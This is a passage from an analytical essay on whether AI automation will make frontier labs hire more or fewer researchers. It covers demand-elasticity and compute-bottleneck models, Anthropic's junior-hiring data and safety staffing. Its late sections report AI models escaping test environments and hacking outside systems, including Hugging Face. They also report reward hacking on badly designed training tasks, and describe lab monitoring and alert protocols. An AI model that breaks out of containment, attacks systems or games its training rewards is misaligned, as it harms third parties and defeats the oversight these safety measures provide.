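Frontier labs are nowhere near that case, since they have untested ideas and rivals to beat. But demand that starts out elastic can become inelastic. In *Automation and jobs*, Bessen (2019) studied two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries. For a century or more, jobs grew along with productivity because people bought much more as prices fell. Once people had about as much as they wanted, further gains in productivity cut jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* says this rise and fall seems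 to be general in manufacturing.

If a lab followed the same path, with e at 1.5 until AI did half of the tasks and 0.5 after that, its research staff would grow from 1,000 to 1,414 and then fall to about 630 by the time AI did 90% of the tasks. But it is hard to say how much research would be "enough" for a lab. A household can have enough cloth, but a lab whose competitor has a better model probably wants more research however much it already does.

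The simple model also leaves out how tasks depend on each other. The newsletter essay explains a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that multiplies the quality of a job's tasks together, so one badly done task can ruin the whole output. Suppose a researcher splits her time equally among four tasks, and AI takes over two of them and does them as well as she did. She can then spend twice as long on each of the other two, and if quality rises in proportion to time, her output quadruples. Her output would still rise if AI did each of its two tasks only slightly more than half as well as she had.

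This makes her more valuable until AI can do all four. A reader commenting on the newsletter essay predicted that such workers would become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) states more generally that cheaper work expands an occupation if demand is elastic and technology is a poor substitute for the people in it.

The essay argues that firms have the strongest reason to automate a job's last remaining task, because they can't save the whole salary until they do. Ordinary firms may therefore put off paying for automation that would leave them with the same number of employees. Frontier labs have less reason to wait, since they are building the automation anyway.

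### A team that grows and then shrinks

The abrupt drop from ten times the staff to none comes from assuming that AI's work is free. The model in *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) includes a price for that work. In the model, a research team has one leader, who supplies judgement, and members who carry out the work. AI gradually takes over the members' tasks, except for any share that only people can ever do.

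At first, cheaper work lets the leader take on so many more projects that the team grows. But a project can never cost less than the AI that carries it out, so the growth in projects eventually slows while the members' share of each project keeps shrinking. Fourie proves that under these assumptions team size has at most one peak. For a team whose members do nothing that AI can't eventually learn, the peak comes when AI covers this share of their tasks:

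s* = (β − r) ÷ (β × (1 − r))

Here r is the price of AI relative to a person for the same task, and β measures how much output depends on carrying out work rather than on the leader's judgement. At Fourie's benchmark values (β = 0.6 and r = 0.1), the team peaks at about 6.5 times its starting size when coverage reaches 93%. It falls to about 2.5 times its starting size at 99%, and at 100% the leader works alone with AI. When Fourie allows for uncertainty about both values, the median peak is at 91% coverage, with a 90% interval from 75% to 97%.

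The team's size may never peak. If AI is too expensive (r at or above β), the team never grows. At the benchmark values, if people remain necessary for more than about 7.4% of the members' tasks, the team grows and never shrinks. That 7.4% excludes judgement, because Fourie assigns all of it to the leader. The need for human judgement therefore protects the people who already direct research, while a newcomer who joins as a member needs some other task that AI can't do.

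Cheaper AI delays the peak. Halving AI's relative price moves the peak from 93% coverage to 96%, because the leader can then afford more projects. But the formula holds prices fixed, and they have been falling quickly.

Fourie also estimates when the peak will occur, using METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. For a team whose work AI can fully learn, the median estimate is early 2027 if researchers adopt AI as soon as it can do the work, and mid-2028 with more realistic delays. If adoption levels off between 80% and 100% of the tasks, the peak arrives in only half of the simulations. Frontier labs adopt their own AI faster than universities do, so the earlier date might be more accurate for them.

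But Fourie tested the model on academics. By the end of 2025, AI had had no detectable effect on the number of authors on 36,186 preprints by 2,279 lead researchers. Fourie thinks too few researchers had adopted AI agents by then, so the result is a baseline, not evidence for or against the model. Unlike a team with one leader, a frontier lab can also hire more leaders. If AI made good research directors much more productive, a lab might recruit dozens of them, each with a smaller team.

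Even if AI can do every task, a lab may not have enough computing power for AI to do them all. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a lab with a fixed number of researchers and fixed computing power for running AI. Suppose the lab has 1,000 researchers and can run AI equivalent to another 3,000, so that AI supplies 75% of its labour. Once AI can do more than 75% of the tasks, spreading it across all of them would leave each with less labour than each task that only people can do. Some researchers therefore go back to tasks that AI could have done.

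Tadepalli finds that the range of tasks AI can do is probably growing fast enough to sustain an acceleration in AI progress, but the amount of research AI does per unit of computing is less clearly growing fast enough. Labs may therefore reach a stage where they have AI that can do almost any research task but can't run enough copies to replace their researchers. People would then keep their jobs for a while. If the same lab could run AI equivalent to 99,000 researchers, its human staff would supply 1% of its research, and each person would be worth employing only if she cost less than the AI that could replace her.

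### Experimental compute as a limit on hiring

Neither of those models includes experimental compute, the computing power that a lab uses for research experiments rather than for final training runs or serving customers. A lab may want 30 times as much research but lack the chips to test that many ideas.

Suppose, in the simple model, that the lab has only enough chips to do twice its original amount of research. With e at 1.5, it reaches this limit when AI does 37% of the tasks, and human labour peaks there at 1.26 times its starting level. When AI does half of the tasks, labour is back to its starting level, because the lab does twice as much research with half as many people per project. When AI does 90%, labour is down to a fifth of its starting level, and the lab needs 200 researchers instead of the 3,162 it would have needed without the limit.

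Once the limit applies, e no longer affects how many people a lab needs. A lab with e at 0.5 also needs 200 people when AI does 90% of the tasks. The case for more hiring therefore depends on both loose limits and strong demand for research.

Nobody knows how tightly a fixed supply of computing would limit what extra researchers could produce. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives a rough estimate that computing takes 59% to 75% of the money labs spend on research. A simple assumption is that each input contributes in proportion to its share of spending. If computing's share is two thirds, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips then produces only 26% more research. Multiplying the number of researchers by 900, as Forethought's interviewees imagined, produces about ten times as much, which fits the interviewees' guesses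 about the pace of progress.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a formula in which computing is somewhat harder to replace. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers using today's chips would speed up software progress about 30-fold. If we limit the amount of research to 30 times the original, the simple model with e at 1.5 gives very different results than it does with a limit of twice the original.

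| Share of tasks AI does | Human labour, no limit | Limit of 30 times | Limit of twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 3.16 | 3.00 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 10.00 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Under the looser limit, the lab's research staff doesn't start to shrink until AI does about 90% of the tasks, but it then shrinks even more steeply. Between 90% and 99%, it goes from three times its original size to less than a third of its original size.

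The limit also rises as labs buy more chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put the growth of experimental compute at about threefold a year. To keep all 1,000 researchers employed when AI does 90% of the tasks, the lab in the example would need to do ten times its original amount of research. If the limit rose in step with compute, it would go from two times the original amount to ten times in about a year and a half. The lab would then employ fewer researchers only if AI's share of the tasks rose from half to 90% in less time than that.

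Some of the new chips go to running AI agents instead of experiments, though. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. Labs might also use AI to reduce their need for chips or to pay for more. One researcher Forethought interviewed suggested using AI labour to write better training data. Another expected labs to use their AI to earn money for more computing power.

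### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

A lab that is short of chips might hire more researchers to design better experiments, or it might find that extra researchers only lengthen the wait for chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out which happens, using data on spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

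Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time. If labs responded by using far more computing per researcher, the two are probably substitutes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this response as the percentage by which computing per researcher rises when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing. Computing and research labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, labs need them in fixed proportions.

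Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing is 2.58, which means that if researchers became twice as expensive relative to computing, a lab would use about six times as much computing per researcher. Their other version counts experiments near the size of the lab's largest models instead of raw computing power. Because those models kept growing, such an experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. This version gives an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments achieves nothing.

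So the same data make computing power and researchers look like strong substitutes or almost perfect complements, depending on whether one assumes that researchers need computing power in general or experiments at the frontier. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions, and there are good reasons to distrust both. Their headcounts include operations and product staff. They also had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of frontier experiments, which could make the second estimate badly wrong.

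Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch AI for the same year, which puts 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in experiments and only 10% in final training runs. That ratio of nine to one is far above the earlier estimate of a third, though the categories may not match exactly.

The baseline estimate also depends heavily on how Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices. A different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make computing and researchers weak complements. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, which is hard to reconcile with this drop. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

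Whitfill and Wu's σ measures how well computing power for experiments can replace thinking, whether humans or AI do the thinking. They count human and AI work together as labour and assume that AI can eventually replace human researchers perfectly, so even a reliable value of σ wouldn't show whether it can.

If σ is high, a lab short of chips will pay for more thinking, but it could buy all of it from AI. If σ is low, a lab that doubles its experiments today also needs about twice as many researchers. Once AI can do the thinking, the same low σ means that another researcher adds almost nothing, because the lab already has more thinkers than its experiments can use. In both cases, human researchers stay valuable only if they can do work that AI can't, or do the same work for less money.

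### Whether AI progress still needs more people

Cunningham and colleagues, who are mostly academic economists, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if labs stopped adding people and chips, a question that bears indirectly on hiring. They start from estimates that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each grown about threefold a year. Algorithmic efficiency rises when training a model to the same ability takes less computing. On those figures, 1% more effort produces about 1% more efficiency.

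They then use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. One point on the index corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 15%. For progress to keep accelerating on its own, a model that scores one point higher must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual gain is 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is about 9% a point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have taken a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would be between 4% and 5% a point.

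Below the threshold, a lab has to keep adding outside inputs to maintain its rate of progress, which supports the case for more hiring. But it could add chips instead of researchers. The 9% is also an average over a period when AI was improving, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. Above the threshold, a lab's progress would already be accelerating, but more researchers might still speed it up.

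Much of the uncertainty exists because the labs don't publish data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them for staff numbers by seniority, with researchers counted separately from engineers. They also ask how much the labs spend on experimental compute in each area, and how much on running AI for research.

Such figures alone can't show what would happen if a lab changed its mix of researchers and chips. Ho and Whitfill want experiments that give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying the number of people too. They concede that this would be expensive and that labs could save money by using AI labour in place of people.

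The easiest proposal to carry out is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If a manager answers 10% for researchers, 60% for computing power and 100% for both, her team is short of chips, and another researcher would spend much of the time waiting for them. If the first two figures are swapped, the lab should be hiring researchers.

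## What changed in hiring at Anthropic as AI took over research work

Anthropic has published some of the staffing data that economists want from the labs. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (16 October 2026), Nathan Wilmers and colleagues trace how the company's hiring changed as agents took over much of its work. Two of the four authors are economists at Anthropic. Wilmers is a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and Regina Catipon is a data scientist at the software company Atlassian, according to NDTV.

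The study used company records that outsiders rarely see. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, lists employment records, AI usage logs, output counts for several kinds of job, staff surveys, calendars, Slack messaging patterns and interviewers' scorecards for thousands of people hired since 2024. The researchers also interviewed 17 employees. They released charts and totals but not the underlying data, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the results.

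| Measure | Start | End | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors among technical hires | 27% | 9% | March 2025 to June 2026 |
| Juniors among technical staff | 21% | 14% | March 2025 to June 2026 |
| Technical staff as a share of the company | 61% | 56% | One year |
| Code contributions per engineer | 1 | 5.1 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Sessions spent managing agents | 10% | 22% | Autumn 2025 to spring 2026 |

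The rows cover different periods, so combining them gives only rough answers. The starting date for the junior shares is also uncertain, since iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) puts it in January 2025.

### Fewer beginners among technical hires

The change started in the teams that used Claude most, which found they could leave more and more of the coding and debugging to it. In January 2026, people in the core technical departments began to discuss whether they still needed as many juniors. Junior job postings had been falling steeply since December. An employee quoted by Hochstein said AI had helped performance engineers, who make code run faster, so much that it "basically overnight changed what we were looking for". In April, engineering and research teams made junior hiring a lower priority.

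In that month's survey, about a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI, compared with a third of machine-learning managers. The machine-learning managers are closer to research, so their answers matter more for researchers' prospects, and most of them did not report hiring less.

Infobae's *Anthropic dejó de contratar juniors* (2026) reports that interviewers for technical jobs mentioned autonomy and judgement in their score cards much more often than in 2024, while mentions of specialist knowledge fell the most. One manager expected AI models to remain good at some things and poor at others, so wanted people who could move between fields. Interviewers noted a candidate's use of AI tools in about 5% of technical assessments in 2024 and in three times as many by 2026. These counts come from software that classified the score cards of people Anthropic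 hired, so they can't show why it turned other candidates down.

Outside the technical departments, the junior share of both hires and staff stayed at about a quarter. Within the technical departments, Infobae reports, the junior share fell most in the jobs where employees used Claude for the most complex tasks.

### How many juniors Anthropic hired

Some coverage made the change sound larger than it was. Infobae ran its story under a headline meaning "Anthropic stopped hiring juniors", and Hale had the impression that hiring as a whole had dropped. But Anthropic roughly tripled its staff in a year. If the technical share fell from 61% to 56% over the same year, technical staff grew by a factor of:

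3 × 56 ÷ 61 ≈ 2.75

Other staff grew about 3.4-fold. If juniors fell from 21% to 14% of technical staff while that staff grew 2.75-fold, the number of juniors still rose by about 80%. The junior share can also fall without anyone losing a job, when a company promotes its juniors.

Gross hiring is harder to work out. Because the junior share of technical hires fell to a third of its earlier level, the number of junior hires fell unless technical hiring at least tripled. The paper gives no count of hires, but staff growth allows a rough estimate, because monthly hiring grows as fast as staff in a company with steady growth and few departures. Growth of 2.75-fold a year comes to about 3.5-fold over the 15 months from March 2025 to June 2026.

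On that assumption, for every 100 technical people Anthropic hired in March 2025, it hired about 350 in June 2026. The number of juniors among them would have risen from 27 to about 32, and the number of more experienced people from 73 to about 318. With the slightly slower growth implied by Anthropic's stock-market filing, the number of juniors would have risen only to 28. Anthropic may therefore have been hiring as many juniors a month as before, while giving nearly all the additional jobs to experienced people.

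Real hiring is less regular than this, and a few slow months could change the result from "as many" to "fewer". The job advertisements also suggest that junior hiring will fall. Junior roles made up only 6% of Anthropic's technical openings by mid-2026. If hires follow advertisements and technical hiring stays flat, junior hiring will drop by a third from its June level. Technical hiring would have to grow by half to prevent any drop.

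Some engineering work may also have moved to other departments, reducing demand for engineers. Sales, finance and recruitment grew faster than the technical teams, and Financial Express reports that this was partly attributed to non-technical staff writing their own software. A sales representative built a dashboard and a system for tracking deals in three to four hours. Non-technical employees' coding sessions with agents rose from two a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026. Managers also doubled their code contributions, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. A company might once have asked a junior engineer to build a small tool for the sales team, though without AI it might never have had the tool built at all.

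### Agents waiting for people

In March 2026, Anthropic's agents worked more total hours than its employees for the first time. In August, counting only agents that employees ran themselves, the ratio of agent to employee hours was six to one across the company and 19 to one in the research organisation. OpenAI reported a ratio of 3.1 to one for its research organisation that summer. The companies may count differently, so the gap is poor evidence that Anthropic had handed more of its research to agents than OpenAI had.

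Anthropic's method produces high numbers, based on the description in Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*. It adds together the time of every subagent (a helper started by another agent), so an agent that runs ten helpers for an hour adds at least ten hours to the total. It also assumes that every employee works 40 hours a week. If they worked 60, the ratio of agent hours to employee hours would fall from six to four.

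In interactive sessions, agents also spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. Suppose an agent works for one hour and waits for four. If people answered twice as fast, the job would take three hours instead of five, and the agent could do two thirds more work in the same time. A waiting agent uses little computing power, so the lab mainly loses time. Hiring another employee would help only if she could answer the agent's questions well, which usually requires knowing the project and what its leaders want. A shortage of human attention may therefore be one reason Anthropic hired experienced people and not beginners.

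The paper estimates how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, assuming they read 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results for four groups.

| Group | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

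An engineer would need more than ten full-time readers to keep up. Anthropic doesn't employ that many, so its engineers must leave most of this text unread. Much of it, such as an agent's notes on steps that worked, may not need reading. The figure shows how quickly complete human review became impossible, but not how much review is enough or how many people a lab should hire to do it.

Employees have responded by managing their agents more. This "meta-work" includes writing instructions for agents, planning their tasks and building displays to monitor them. Software that classified 2,000 one-line chat summaries put meta-work at 22% in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. Infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29%. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than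 a year earlier.

Some of this management could also be automated. One engineer complained that agents ask for help as insistently with trivial problems as with urgent ones. Employees have built an agent to sort these requests, and they have agents review each other's work. If these tools work well, each person will be able to direct more agents, and the shortage of human attention will become a weaker reason to hire.

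A team at Anthropic has already automated its own job. It used to write the short texts in Claude's interface, such as the greetings users see. In spring 2026 the team built a system in which agents wrote them, so Anthropic no longer needed people for the work it had hired the team to do. The team's members stayed at the company and moved on to writing instructions and tests for Claude.

### Engineers who adopted agents and engineers who did not

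Output per person rose in many jobs as agents spread. Between December 2025 and May 2026, queries per data scientist and contracts processed per legal staff member both rose 3.1-fold, deals per salesperson rose 1.7-fold, and hires per recruiter rose 1.4-fold. But Anthropic's business was booming, and a salesperson can close more deals simply because more customers want the product.

To isolate the effect of coding agents, the study compared 192 engineers who adopted them during the period with 74 who did not. Engineers counted as adopters from the first month in which they used agents in at least five sessions. The study then measured how much each person's output changed, adjusting for lasting differences between people and for changes that affected everyone in a given month.

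For example, suppose an adopter goes from 100 lines of code a day to 250, while a non-adopter goes from 100 to 120 over the same months. The method attributes 20 of the adopter's 150 extra lines to general conditions and the other 130 to agents. The authors found a sharp increase in code after adoption.

They also checked whether the extra code was worse by comparing code agents wrote with code people wrote by hand, matching each pair by author, month and part of the codebase. Engineers deleted or reversed the two kinds at about the same rate. That is reassuring, but bad code can survive if nobody has time to look at it, and few people at Anthropic had time to look at much of the code.

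This is the most careful part of the study, but the engineers chose when to adopt agents. Someone about to start an ambitious project has more reason to try them and would have written more code anyway. The study acknowledges this problem. Controlling for lasting differences between engineers doesn't solve it, because the new project begins at about the same time as the engineer starts using agents.

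The comparison also doesn't measure hiring. It is good evidence that agents made engineers write more code, but that is compatible with hiring either fewer engineers or more. The paper doesn't compare how many juniors teams went on to hire after adopting agents early or late, though Anthropic should have the records to do so.

### Whether AI caused the fall in junior hiring

The simplest alternative explanation is growth. A company that triples in a year needs people who can start new teams without much supervision, and it has few experienced employees with time to train beginners. Anthropic's success also means it can attract experienced people who would once have turned it down. Both effects would lower the share of junior hires even if AI wrote no code.

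Growth alone doesn't fit the rest of the data very well. Anthropic's non-technical departments grew faster than its technical ones, but their junior share hardly changed. If rapid growth always favoured experienced people, that share should have fallen too. This makes AI the more likely cause of most of the fall in technical departments, but it doesn't rule growth out, because sales teams may find beginners easier to train than research teams do.

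The technology industry's longer-running shift away from hiring beginners may also have contributed. Shibu, in *AI Is Dramatically Decreasing Entry-Level Hiring at Big Tech Companies*, cites SignalFire data showing that new graduates fell from 30% of startups' hires in 2019 to under 6% in 2024. New graduates and juniors aren't the same group, but Anthropic's 27% for juniors in early 2025 looks high for the time, so the company may partly have been catching up with what others had already done.

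For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of coding sessions. Respondents used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year before, and thought it made them 50% more productive on average, up from 20%. Yet more than half said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. Most said they kept high-level design for themselves, although they expected that to change.

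Before August 2025, Claude was probably not good enough to replace many junior employees, so if the junior share fell a long way before then, the cause was probably something other than automation. The steep drop in job advertisements that began in December 2025 fits automation much better, because code contributions per engineer began to multiply in the same months. By August 2026, according to Anthropic's own index, Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development.

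The 2025 survey also has weaknesses. Employees answered under their own names, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply. Of the people the researchers contacted directly, 31% responded. The researchers also warn that METR found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up. But these biases would mostly exaggerate Claude's usefulness, so they make it even less likely that AI explains an early fall in junior hiring.

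Outside critics have focused on Anthropic's motives. The Guardian quoted several of them on 23 October, when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said the report took the perspective of "a company that wants to sell shares" and that no independent auditors had assessed it. Anthropic did not respond to the Guardian's request for comment.

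Posada's objection is weaker against the junior shares than against the explanation for them. Inventing the shares shortly before a stock sale would have been risky for Anthropic, because they come from employment records that former employees or regulators could challenge. The explanation is easier to slant. Investors would much rather hear that Anthropic hires fewer juniors because its product is so good than because experienced people now want to work there. The most direct evidence for the AI explanation is the managers' survey, which relies on employees' opinions of their own company's product.

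Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University told the Guardian that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Speaking of the labour market as a whole, he suggested that companies might be reversing their pandemic hiring, or crediting AI with layoffs they wanted anyway. A reversal of pandemic hiring can't explain Anthropic's figures, because the company had only 85 employees at the start of 2023. But the figures could reflect managers' preference for experienced candidates, with AI as a convenient justification.

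AI probably caused much of Anthropic's shift towards hiring experienced people, especially from December 2025. The case that it reduced the total number of researchers Anthropic hired is far weaker, because technical hiring grew throughout.

### Where experienced researchers come from

A company that hires for judgement has to find people who already have it. Infobae argues that people learn judgement by making mistakes on small tasks alongside someone more experienced, and Anthropic now gives those tasks to agents. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told the Guardian that shifting work to AI while hiring fewer beginners was "shortsighted".

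The 2025 interviews give this worry some support. A senior engineer said he could tell when Claude was wrong because he had learned software engineering "the hard way", and that if he were starting out now, he would have to make a deliberate effort to keep improving. Another employee said Claude had proposed a clever but dangerous solution, as a very talented junior might, and that it took experience to see the danger. Staff also said juniors brought them fewer questions, although one senior engineer thought the juniors got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

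Anthropic can avoid the problem for now by hiring people whom other companies trained, but that gets harder if those companies also rely on people trained elsewhere. In November, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) described interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people reported few layoffs but less hiring. These companies are Anthropic's customers, so they can't be taken as representative of employers in general. If their cuts fall mostly on beginners, as Anthropic's have, there will be fewer experienced candidates in five or ten years, but a lab that expects AI to do its research by 2028 has little reason to plan for that.

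## Whether labs will want more or fewer safety researchers

Safety researchers mainly work on making AI systems behave as intended, testing them for danger or understanding how they work inside. A lab could keep hiring them to check what AI does even after it stops hiring other researchers, unless it leaves the checking to AI or does less of it.

### How many safety researchers there are

Outsiders have to estimate how many people at the labs work on safety, as Olson (2026) roughly did for Bloomberg in March in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she estimated that about 373 people worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their combined staff of more than 11,000. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and DeepMind together.

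According to a 2025 estimate, the whole field of technical AI safety has about 620 full-time researchers, including those at universities and non-profits. The estimate is based on how many people each organisation would need to do the work in its research plans and publications.

| Group | Date | Safety staff | Kind of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs together | March 2026 | about 373 | Columnist's rough estimate |
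| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 200 | Columnist's rough estimate |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | March 2026 | about 170 | What remains of the total |
| xAI | March 2026 | 2 or 3 | Columnist's rough estimate |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 15 | Estimate from published research |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | 30 | Estimate from published research |
| Whole technical field | 2025 | about 620 | Estimate from published research |

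The two figures for OpenAI differ by a factor of 13, which is too much for hiring to plausibly explain. Mentat points out that the March estimate doesn't define "safety", so it may include, for example, people who stop ChatGPT from helping with fraud. The 2025 count probably misses people who publish little. Its compiler conceded that the figures for Anthropic and DeepMind might be too low.

By the same count, the technical field has grown about 21% a year. If Anthropic's safety staff had grown only that fast since the end of 2024, their share of its workforce would have fallen by about three quarters, because total staff grew 5.6-fold. Anthropic probably hired safety researchers faster than that. But no two public counts of one lab's safety staff use the same definition, so outsiders can't tell whether safety hiring has kept up with other hiring.

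### The teams OpenAI dissolved

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike went to Anthropic to do much the same job, so his move did not reduce the number of safety researchers in the industry.

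Fortune (2024) took Leike's move as a sign that a record of caring about safety might help companies recruit. If so, a lab has a reason to employ safety researchers regardless of how much checking its models need, because other researchers may prefer to work at a lab that takes the danger seriously.

OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. In July 2026 it merged its safety and research organisations under one vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). At the end of that month it broke up its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes. Senior staff in separate teams took over subjects such as biological and cyber risks, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Engadget's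 *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

These changes are weak evidence that OpenAI employs fewer safety researchers. Olson's estimate of about 200 came after the company had dissolved three of the four teams, and people whose team disappears often do similar work elsewhere in the company. Merging safety into research might even get more researchers to work on safety. The changes look worse for applicants, because a separate team has a manager who can argue for new posts. When its duties pass to senior people who already have other jobs, there may be no junior vacancies.

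### How labs staffed their response to the 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then investigated its own tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and by September some were urging executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards.

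Anthropic made its largest known transfer of staff before the July incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that the security team began in early April to strengthen the company's defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards. Fortune (2026) also dates the start of the transfer to April, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) can make it look like a reaction to the July incidents by covering it alongside the pauses that followed them.

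The transfer was temporary. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. There were almost as many of these engineers (150) as the safety staff that Olson's figures imply for Anthropic and DeepMind together (170), which suggests that a lab can find a lot of extra labour without recruiting anyone. But product engineers can't easily replace specialists in alignment, the study of how to make AI act as people intend. Most of the work Anthropic lists was ordinary computer security, such as blocking outbound network traffic and removing unnecessary access to model weights.

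Anthropic also ran short of people to check the simulated tasks its models train on. A badly designed task can reward a model for cheating. Software flagged suspicious tasks, but a person had to judge each flag, and by spring 2026 faults were appearing faster than the company could deal with them. Anthropic froze all changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms.

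Such mistakes can be dangerous. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, and in simulations the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. That is a strong reason to want more careful reviewers, but Anthropic's published remedies don't mention new hires. They are a rebuilt review process, stricter rules for dismissing flags, and more help from the people who design the tasks.

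OpenAI introduced software that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Someone has to be on duty at all times to answer these alerts. There are 168 hours in a week, so this takes at least five people working 40 hours each. A lab could run twice as many agents with the same five people as long as the number of alerts didn't rise much.

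The clearest example of outside recruitment after the Hugging Face attack was OpenAI's search for communications staff. It advertised several jobs explaining its safety work to the public, including one for a "strategic narrative and impact lead", according to Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety*. Demand for security specialists was already high. In one recent analysis, nearly half of the lab jobs listed by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, called for information security skills. So the incidents may well lead labs to hire more people for safety in the broad sense without creating many jobs for alignment researchers.

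### Safety cases and audits

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as a goal, because making them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft is hard. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

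A compulsory review before release could make safety researchers much more valuable. Suppose each week of delay in releasing a model costs a lab $50 million in sales. Ten more researchers at $1.3 million each would cost $13 million a year, so they would pay for themselves by shortening one delay by two days. Without a compulsory review, the lab could release the model on time whether or not the researchers had finished their work.

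Hiring more safety staff speeds up a release only if a shortage of staff is causing the delay. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. If nobody knows how to correct a model's behaviour, more people writing documents won't get it released sooner, although good alignment researchers might. OpenAI has accepted slower releases, which reduces the pressure to recruit quickly.

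AI will also do some of the new work. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines call for both AI agents and people to check training data, and for someone on call to respond to alerts. OpenAI already tests its defences by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. People would still have to judge whether the evidence was good enough, but a few senior reviewers could do this for many models.

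Laws that require audits, such as Illinois's SB 315, would create some jobs outside the labs, because auditors are more credible when they don't work for the company they audit. Labs would still need people to assemble evidence and answer the auditors' questions. They could hire compliance staff for this or assign it to their existing researchers. Those researchers would then have less time for research, which might justify hiring more of them. It's unclear how many jobs audits will create, inside or outside the labs.

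### Outside evaluators with access to the labs

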